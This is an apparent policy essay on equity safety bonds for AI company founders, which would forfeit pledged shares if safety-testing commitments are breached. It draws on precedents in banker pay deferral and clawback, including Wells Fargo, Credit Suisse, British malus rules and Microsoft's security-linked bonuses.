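A judge who profits from finding a violation can cause problems even without lying. Dickens and colleagues note that an employer holding a worker's bond may inspect her more often than it promised, because inspections are sometimes mistaken and each one is another chance to collect. Workers who foresee this won't post large bonds. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this conflict limits the typical employer, but it probably matters more for an AI company, where a single finding could be worth billions of dollars and outsiders can't easily check it.

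Even if the shares go to a charity, whoever decides whether to bring a case can threaten the founder with one. If she has $7.2 billion in escrow and a baseless claim has a 5% chance of success, the claim would cost her $360 million on average, and she might pay almost that much to settle it. The recipient should therefore be able to submit evidence but not to bring a case. An independent monitor on a fixed fee could decide which cases to bring, and the bond's terms could void any settlement that the panel hasn't approved.

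### Taking shares from a founder who kept her promise

Even an impartial panel will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a founder has pledged 36% of a $20 billion holding, and each year there is a 2% chance that she forfeits the pledged shares even though the company kept its commitment. That risk costs her an average of $144 million a year. Over five years, the chance of at least one wrongful forfeiture is almost 10%.

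The panel could demand stronger proof, but it would then miss more real breaches. Suppose the company makes one major release a year and skipping the tests would raise its value by 10%. With a 25% chance of catching a breach and a 2% chance of a wrongful finding, the founder needs to pledge 39%, and wrongful findings cost her an average of $157 million a year. If stronger proof lowers those chances to 20% and 0.5%, she needs to pledge 47%, but the average cost falls to $47 million a year. An honest founder should therefore prefer to pledge more and have the panel require stronger proof.

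Procedure can also reduce mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. The shares should stay in escrow until all appeals are over, because a court might otherwise reverse the finding after the recipient had spent the money.

### The incentive to hide a breach

The opposite error is to return the shares to a founder who hid a breach, and a large stake makes hiding more attractive. Suppose the same founder discovers that a manager skipped a required test. If she reports it, she forfeits $7.2 billion. If she says nothing, she has a 25% chance of being found out, so she loses $1.8 billion on average, which is $5.4 billion less than if she reports it. Anything that lowers the chance of discovery by ten percentage points, such as keeping poor records or restricting what auditors can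 see, saves her another $720 million on average.

A bond can reduce the forfeiture for a founder who reports a breach herself. If she would forfeit only 9% of her holding, or $1.8 billion, she would lose no more by reporting than by staying silent. She still wouldn't profit from deliberately skipping the test and then confessing, because forfeiting 9% would roughly cancel a 10% gain. The bond could make reporting clearly the better choice by lowering the forfeiture further and requiring the company to withdraw the model until it had finished the tests. Withdrawing it would remove most of the gain. The discount should end once an investigation begins, or she could wait to see whether anyone noticed the breach. She should forfeit everything in escrow if she lies to the auditor or destroys records.

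Employees may know about a breach even if the founder stays silent. Anthropic lets staff report violations of its safety policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. But reports of violations go to the company's own executives and directors, who may keep a confirmed breach private. A bond should let employees report breaches directly to the monitor, and the company should agree in advance not to treat this as a breach of confidentiality.

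State law also gives whistleblowers some protection. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois has strengthened companies' duties on internal whistleblower reports.

Protection from retaliation may not be enough to persuade an employee who owns shares to report a breach. If she has $5 million in unpledged stock and the price falls by 30% when the breach becomes public, reporting it costs her $1.5 million. A reward paid from the forfeited shares could cover that loss. But even 1% of $7.2 billion would be $72 million, which might tempt someone to exaggerate a lapse or cause one. The reward should therefore have a cap and exclude anyone who took part in the breach.

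## Evidence from banks and other companies that made pay forfeitable

Since the 2008 financial crisis, boards and governments have taken back hundreds of millions of dollars from bankers. These cases show that they can cancel pay they haven't yet handed over, though usually only years after the misconduct and after outsiders have exposed it. They are much weaker evidence that the threat of losing pay deters misconduct.

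### Why reformers wanted bankers' pay held back

An annual bonus can reward a banker for profits that later turn into losses. Suppose a trader earns her bank $20 million a year by insuring other firms against a rare default, and gets a tenth of that as a bonus. If the default happens in the sixth year and costs the bank $500 million, she keeps the $10 million in bonuses from the first five years.

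Governments often rescue large banks whose failure would damage the economy. This makes the problem worse, because owners and managers keep the profits from risky business while taxpayers bear much of the loss.

*Regulation of Executive Compensation in Financial Services* (2010), by a group of academics called the Squam Lake Working Group, proposed that large banks withhold part of each senior manager's pay, for example 20% for five years, as a fixed sum of money. Managers would lose the withheld pay if the bank went bankrupt or needed extraordinary government help. At that rate, a manager earning $10 million a year would eventually have about $10 million at stake.

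The group wanted regulators to define extraordinary help precisely. An injection of government capital would count, but borrowing from the Federal Reserve's ordinary lending facility wouldn't. Managers who resigned would still have to wait for their money, since otherwise they might leave as soon as they saw trouble coming. The group also expected the holdback to make managers of a weak bank look for a buyer or new capital before the bank needed a rescue.

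*Aligning Incentives at Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (Sanders 2014) summarises a 2013 version of the proposal that tied the holdback to the bank's regulatory capital ratio. This ratio measures how large a loss the bank can absorb, so managers could lose their money before the bank failed.

### Why two leading proposals avoided shares

The Squam Lake group rejected shares because shareholders can profit from a gamble that loses money overall. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and owes $90 billion, so its shares are worth $10 billion. It can take a gamble that is equally likely to gain $20 billion or lose $30 billion, for an average loss of $5 billion. The shares will be worth $30 billion if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of $15 billion. Shareholders gain on average because lenders or taxpayers bear the last $20 billion of the loss.

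A manager who owns $10 million of these shares gains $5 million on average from the gamble. If the bank gives her another $12 million in shares and holds them back for five years, her average gain rises to $11 million. If it holds back $12 million in cash instead, the gamble gives her an even chance of losing that cash, an average loss of $6 million, which outweighs the $5 million gain on her own shares.

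In *Enhancing Financial Stability by Improving Culture in the Financial Services Industry* (2014), William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, applied a similar idea to misconduct. He noted that the largest American banks had paid far more than $100 billion in fines since 2008, at the expense of shareholders who could hardly have known what was going on inside the banks. He wanted banks to pay senior managers and the main risk-takers partly in deferred debt, a promise to pay them a fixed sum later. He called this a "performance bond" because a large fine would come partly out of it.

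Suppose a regulator fines a bank $1 billion, and its managers and risk-takers hold $600 million in deferred debt. They might lose all of it, leaving shareholders to pay the other $400 million. An executive with 2% of the debt would then lose $12 million. If shareholders paid the whole fine instead, an executive with 0.01% of the shares would lose $100,000.

Dudley suggested that none of this debt vest for five years and that it then vest evenly over the next five, because misconduct often takes many years to come to light and result in a fine. People who left the bank could still lose their unvested debt. He hoped this would encourage employees to stay and fix problems instead of leaving, and to monitor their colleagues.

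If a fine used up too much of the deferred debt, the bank would pay its managers less up front and defer more until they had posted a new bond. An equity safety bond needs a similar rule, because it can't discourage another breach once a founder has forfeited everything in escrow.

### Whether the argument against shares applies to a broken promise

The case against shares is much weaker when a broken commitment triggers forfeiture, because a breach can be discovered while the shares still have their value.

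Suppose the bank in the example has promised not to take such gambles, there is a 50% chance that someone will discover a breach, and the manager has pledged all $10 million of her shares. If the bank gambles, her shares are worth $15 million on average before any forfeiture, but she keeps them only half the time, so she ends up with an average of $7.5 million. If the bank keeps its promise, she has $10 million. Pledging two-thirds of her shares would be just enough to cancel her average gain from the gamble.

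The Squam Lake argument still applies to dangerous conduct that the bond doesn't cover, so it matters where the pledged shares come from. A founder who pledges shares she already owns has no more to gain from risk than before. But if a company gives a new executive an extra $50 million in shares so that she has something to forfeit, the grant also increases her reward for taking risks that the bond doesn't cover. The company would do better to hold back a fixed sum from her pay.

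Dudley's trigger is closer to that of a safety bond, because it depends on misconduct rather than insolvency. It also needs no private panel, since a regulator or court has already set the fine. But it works only if the fines are large. If an AI developer's managers had $600 million in deferred debt and the state fined the company $1 million, the managers would lose at most $1 million in total.

### Wells Fargo's forfeitures in 2016 and 2017

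Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo, under heavy pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts and credit cards that customers hadn't asked for. On September 8, 2016, the bank settled with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney. KQED's *Wells Fargo Claws Back $75 Million More From 2 Executives* reports a penalty of $185 million.

The board then took back pay in several steps, which Wells Fargo (2017) and the board's own *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describe.

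| Who lost it | What they lost | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---:|
| John Stumpf, chief executive | Unvested share awards | September 2016 | $41 million |
| John Stumpf | Incentive pay he had received in March 2016 | April 2017 | $28 million |
| Carrie Tolstedt, head of retail banking | Unvested share awards | September 2016 | $19 million |
| Carrie Tolstedt | Outstanding stock options | April 2017 | $47 million |
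| Eight other senior executives | Bonuses for 2016 and up to half of a 2014 share award | February 2017 | $32 million |

The bank put the total at more than $180 million, about as much as the penalty. It had already paid out only about a fifth of what Stumpf and Tolstedt lost. The rest was pay it still held or options it could cancel, which fits the earlier point that clawback is the hardest method.

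According to Wells Fargo, allegations of sales abuses, and the dismissals and resignations that followed, rose from the second quarter of 2007 and peaked at the end of 2013. The top executives forfeited nothing until more than nine years after the rise began and almost three years after the peak. By then, about 5,300 employees had lost their jobs over the abuses, between January 2011 and March 2016.

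Concealment caused part of the delay. The board's report found that Tolstedt and her risk officer had kept the number of dismissals from the directors, who learned the full figure from the settlements. Tolstedt rejected the findings, according to DW. But the directors also had warnings they could have acted on. A newspaper exposed the abuses in Los Angeles in late 2013, and the city sued in May 2015.

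Wells Fargo is a better test of whether a board can take executives' pay than of whether a clear threat would have changed their behaviour. The executives held tens of millions of dollars in unvested shares, but nobody had told them in advance how many they would forfeit for a given number of fake accounts, and they had little reason to expect such a penalty. After traders in JPMorgan's London office lost more than $6.2 billion, the board halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012, leaving him with $11.5 million, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Wells Fargo CEO to forfeit $41M* (2016).

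A much larger forfeiture happened outside banking. In 2007 William McGuire, the former head of the health insurer UnitedHealth, agreed to give up more than $600 million in benefits after investors claimed that he had received improperly backdated stock options. That is more than the $500 million in the founder's bond, so a forfeiture of that size is evidently possible. But McGuire's dispute was over the options themselves, and forfeiture is easier to justify in such a case than over a safety test.

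Wells Fargo's board also held executives jointly responsible for the damage to the bank. The eight who lost $32 million included the heads of risk, law, personnel and audit. The board was more lenient with some senior leaders in the retail bank because they had tried in good faith to challenge the sales targets. A bond that covers several executives could make a similar exception for anyone who objected in writing before the breach.

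### Credit Suisse and the Swiss courts

In March 2023 UBS took over its failing rival Credit Suisse with the support of the Swiss government. The government ordered Credit Suisse to cancel all outstanding bonuses for its executive board, half for managers one level below, and a quarter for managers two levels below.

The Swiss government's order on variable pay at Credit Suisse affected just over 1,000 people and took CHF 62 million from them, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Federal Council measures concerning variable remuneration at Credit Suisse/UBS* (2024). The fall in the share price had already reduced the value of employees' deferred pay from CHF 2.76 billion when the bank awarded it to CHF 635 million when the government acted. Employees lost another CHF 356 million on pay linked to AT1 bonds, which regulators can write off when a bank is in trouble.

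Much of the stake was gone before anyone ordered a forfeiture, as can happen with a bond that pays out only after a catastrophe. The losses also show that large employee holdings of deferred shares may not be enough to save a company, although most of these employees had little influence over what went wrong.

The government limited the cuts to the top three levels because it thought the responsibility lay there. It also feared that wider cuts would drive away people the bank needed. It left pay at UBS alone, partly because an uncompetitive pay system could have endangered the whole bank.

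Twelve of the affected managers challenged the order and won, according to the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *No bonus reductions for former CS Managers* (2025). The court found that the government had no sufficient legal basis for permanent cuts, as it read the Banking Act as allowing only a temporary stop on payments. According to Swissinfo, it also held that the managers' responsibility for the collapse was legally irrelevant because the Act didn't provide for pay cuts as a punishment for misconduct. The bonuses stayed frozen while the government and UBS appealed.

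On September 16, 2026, Switzerland's Supreme Court reversed that decision. The Act lets the government order measures "for the duration" of state support, and much of the argument concerned that phrase. According to cash.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader*, the judges read it as limiting when the government could act, not how long the cuts could last. They saw the cuts as a way to keep public money from funding unreasonable bonuses, not as a punishment. They also noted that the pay plans had warned employees that bonuses could be cancelled.

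The court held that repayment of the state aid did not entitle the managers to the money. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*, the court said that paying them would have let them benefit from the rescue after a delay and created "perverse incentives". The ruling is final. The average cut was CHF 68,000, compared with average cash pay of about CHF 1.4 million in the managers' last year at the bank.

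It took three and a half years to settle whether the government could cancel these fairly small sums. A privately agreed bond can avoid this dispute if its terms state plainly that the loss is permanent, even if the problem is later fixed. The government had no power to order repayment of bonuses already paid to managers, and could only tell Credit Suisse to look into recovering them.

The loss of the AT1 pay may not be final either. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the write-off of the AT1 bonds had no legal basis, and UBS is appealing.

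### Malus and clawback in Britain

Britain has gone further than the United States in making bankers' pay forfeitable. In 2016, American agencies proposed rules that would have made large banks defer around half of senior executives' incentive pay, but they never adopted them.

British banks must be able to apply malus, which cancels deferred pay before the bank pays it out. Misbehaviour, a serious error, a major failure of risk management or a sharp fall in the business's financial performance can justify it. Since 2015 banks have also had to be able to claw back bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. For senior managers this can extend to ten years if an investigation is under way. A fall in financial performance alone doesn't justify clawback.

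The best-known British cases have mostly involved pay the bank still held. In 2012 Lloyds cut the deferred bonuses of its former chief executive, Eric Daniels, and other executives over the mis-selling of payment protection insurance. Daniels lost 40% of his £1.45 million bonus for 2010. The bank had set aside £3.2 billion to compensate customers. In 2018 Barclays cut the bonus of its chief executive, Jes Staley, by £500,000 because he had tried to identify a whistleblower.

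Staley later lost much more. In October 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority decided to ban him from senior roles in finance over a misleading 2019 letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays announced the same day that he would not receive £17.8 million in bonuses and deferred shares. He had left the bank almost two years earlier, so his case illustrates why pay should stay at risk after someone resigns.

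It is hard to say how often British banks use these powers, because they rarely name the people affected. Malus appears to be much more common than clawback. If cases are rare, the rules may be deterring misconduct, banks may be failing to detect it, or boards may prefer to avoid a dispute with a former colleague.

In October 2025 British regulators cut the minimum deferral period for senior managers' bonuses from seven years to four, and let payments start after one year instead of three. They wanted to make the rules less burdensome and help British banks compete for staff. A bank can now pay the deferred part of a bonus in four equal instalments from the first year to the fourth, instead of five from the third year to the seventh. If misconduct comes to light three and a half years after the award, a bank using the new schedule still holds 25% of the deferred pay, compared with 80% under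 the old one.

If regulators can't keep a seven-year rule in an industry they have supervised for decades, AI developers that compete for staff may not voluntarily keep a long escrow for employees. This is less of a problem with founders, who have less reason to leave for a rival.

### Research on deferral and clawbacks

Longer deferral isn't always better, even if staff would accept it. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a bank whose owners don't bear the full cost of a failure. The owners choose how to pay a manager who can work harder at controlling risk. Evidence about her work arrives gradually, but she prefers to be paid early.

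If a banker values money 10% less for each year she has to wait, $1 million due in five years is worth about $590,000 to her today. A regulator who imposes a long delay therefore makes it more expensive for the bank to motivate her. The owners can respond by offering a weaker incentive, which leads her to put less effort into controlling risk than before the rule.

In the model, delaying pay for a very long time always worsens risk control, and a moderate delay reliably improves it only if the manager has good job offers elsewhere. The bank then has to raise her pay to keep her, and because the extra pay also depends on good results, she has more reason to be careful. If she has no such offers, the effect of a moderate delay depends on how quickly evidence about her work arrives.

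AI executives usually have good outside offers, which is mildly encouraging for a rule that defers their pay for a few years. The model is less relevant to a founder who puts existing shares in escrow, because no employer can respond by redesigning the rest of her compensation. Because the model is theoretical, it also can't show how many years would be too long at a real company.

Clawbacks can change how people misbehave without reducing the total amount of misbehavior. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu, 2015) compared American companies that chose to adopt clawbacks with similar companies that did not. These clawbacks applied when a company had to correct its accounts, much like those later required by Rule 10D-1.

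Suppose a company is about to miss its profit target by $10 million. Its managers could overestimate how many customers will pay their bills, which would raise reported profit but might later require a correction. They could instead cut research spending by $10 million, which would also raise profit and keep the accounts accurate.

After adopting clawbacks, companies managed earnings less through accounting choices and more through operating decisions, and total earnings management didn't fall. The shift was stronger in companies with good growth opportunities or many short-term investors. Profitability and share performance improved for a while, then reversed after three years. The companies had chosen to adopt clawbacks, so they may have differed from the others in ways the comparison didn't account for. Still, one would expect this pattern when a penalty covers only one of two ways to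 reach a target.

This is the best evidence here for the earlier worry that a bond tied to a list of tests would draw effort away from unlisted dangers. The same four researchers had found in 2012 that companies corrected their accounts less often after adopting clawbacks. The penalty did seem to change the behaviour it covered, so a bond may be worth having for a test that matters in itself.

### Microsoft's security-linked pay

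Microsoft is a closer comparison to an AI developer than a bank is, because it tied pay to technical safety. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the email accounts of American officials through Microsoft's systems. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

In May 2024 Microsoft said part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress the next month that, from July 2024, one-third of the individual-performance part of the leaders' bonuses would depend on security. If that part made up 30% of a $10 million bonus, $1 million of the bonus would depend on security.

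The clearest effect on pay came before this formula applied, when chief executive Satya Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year that ended in June 2024 because of the security failures. He received a bonus of $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. But his total pay for the year, most of it in shares, rose by 63% to $79.1 million, and it rose again the following year, to $96.5 million.

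The arrangement shows that a large technology company can judge its executives partly on security. It is a much weaker commitment than a safety bond, because the directors assess progress after the fact and only a small part of one year's pay is at stake. Outsiders also can't easily tell from the size of a bonus whether a security failure reduced it.

### What banks have that AI developers lack

Bank supervisors can demand documents and inspect a bank without its consent. Even so, it took two federal regulators and a city attorney to reveal the full number of dismissals at Wells Fargo. The board's investigation then took about six months and involved 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. A founder's deposit for audit fees should be large enough to cover an investigation near that scale, which would cost far more than a routine audit.

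Banks also publish audited accounts under common rules. A holdback can depend on a capital ratio because every large bank has to calculate one. AI developers have no common measure of how carefully they tested a model, so a safety bond has to rely on simpler facts, such as whether an evaluator signed a report.

Banks have decades of data on defaults, frauds and fines. When Dudley suggested keeping pay at risk for ten years, he could point to recent cases. Nobody has comparable data on how long a breach of an AI safety commitment stays hidden. A skipped test may be discovered sooner than fake bank accounts, because the release date is public and the evaluator knows whether it did the work. If a company deliberately ran a test badly, that could stay hidden for much longer, so an escrow that covers only skipped tests can be shorter than one that also covers deliberately bad testing.
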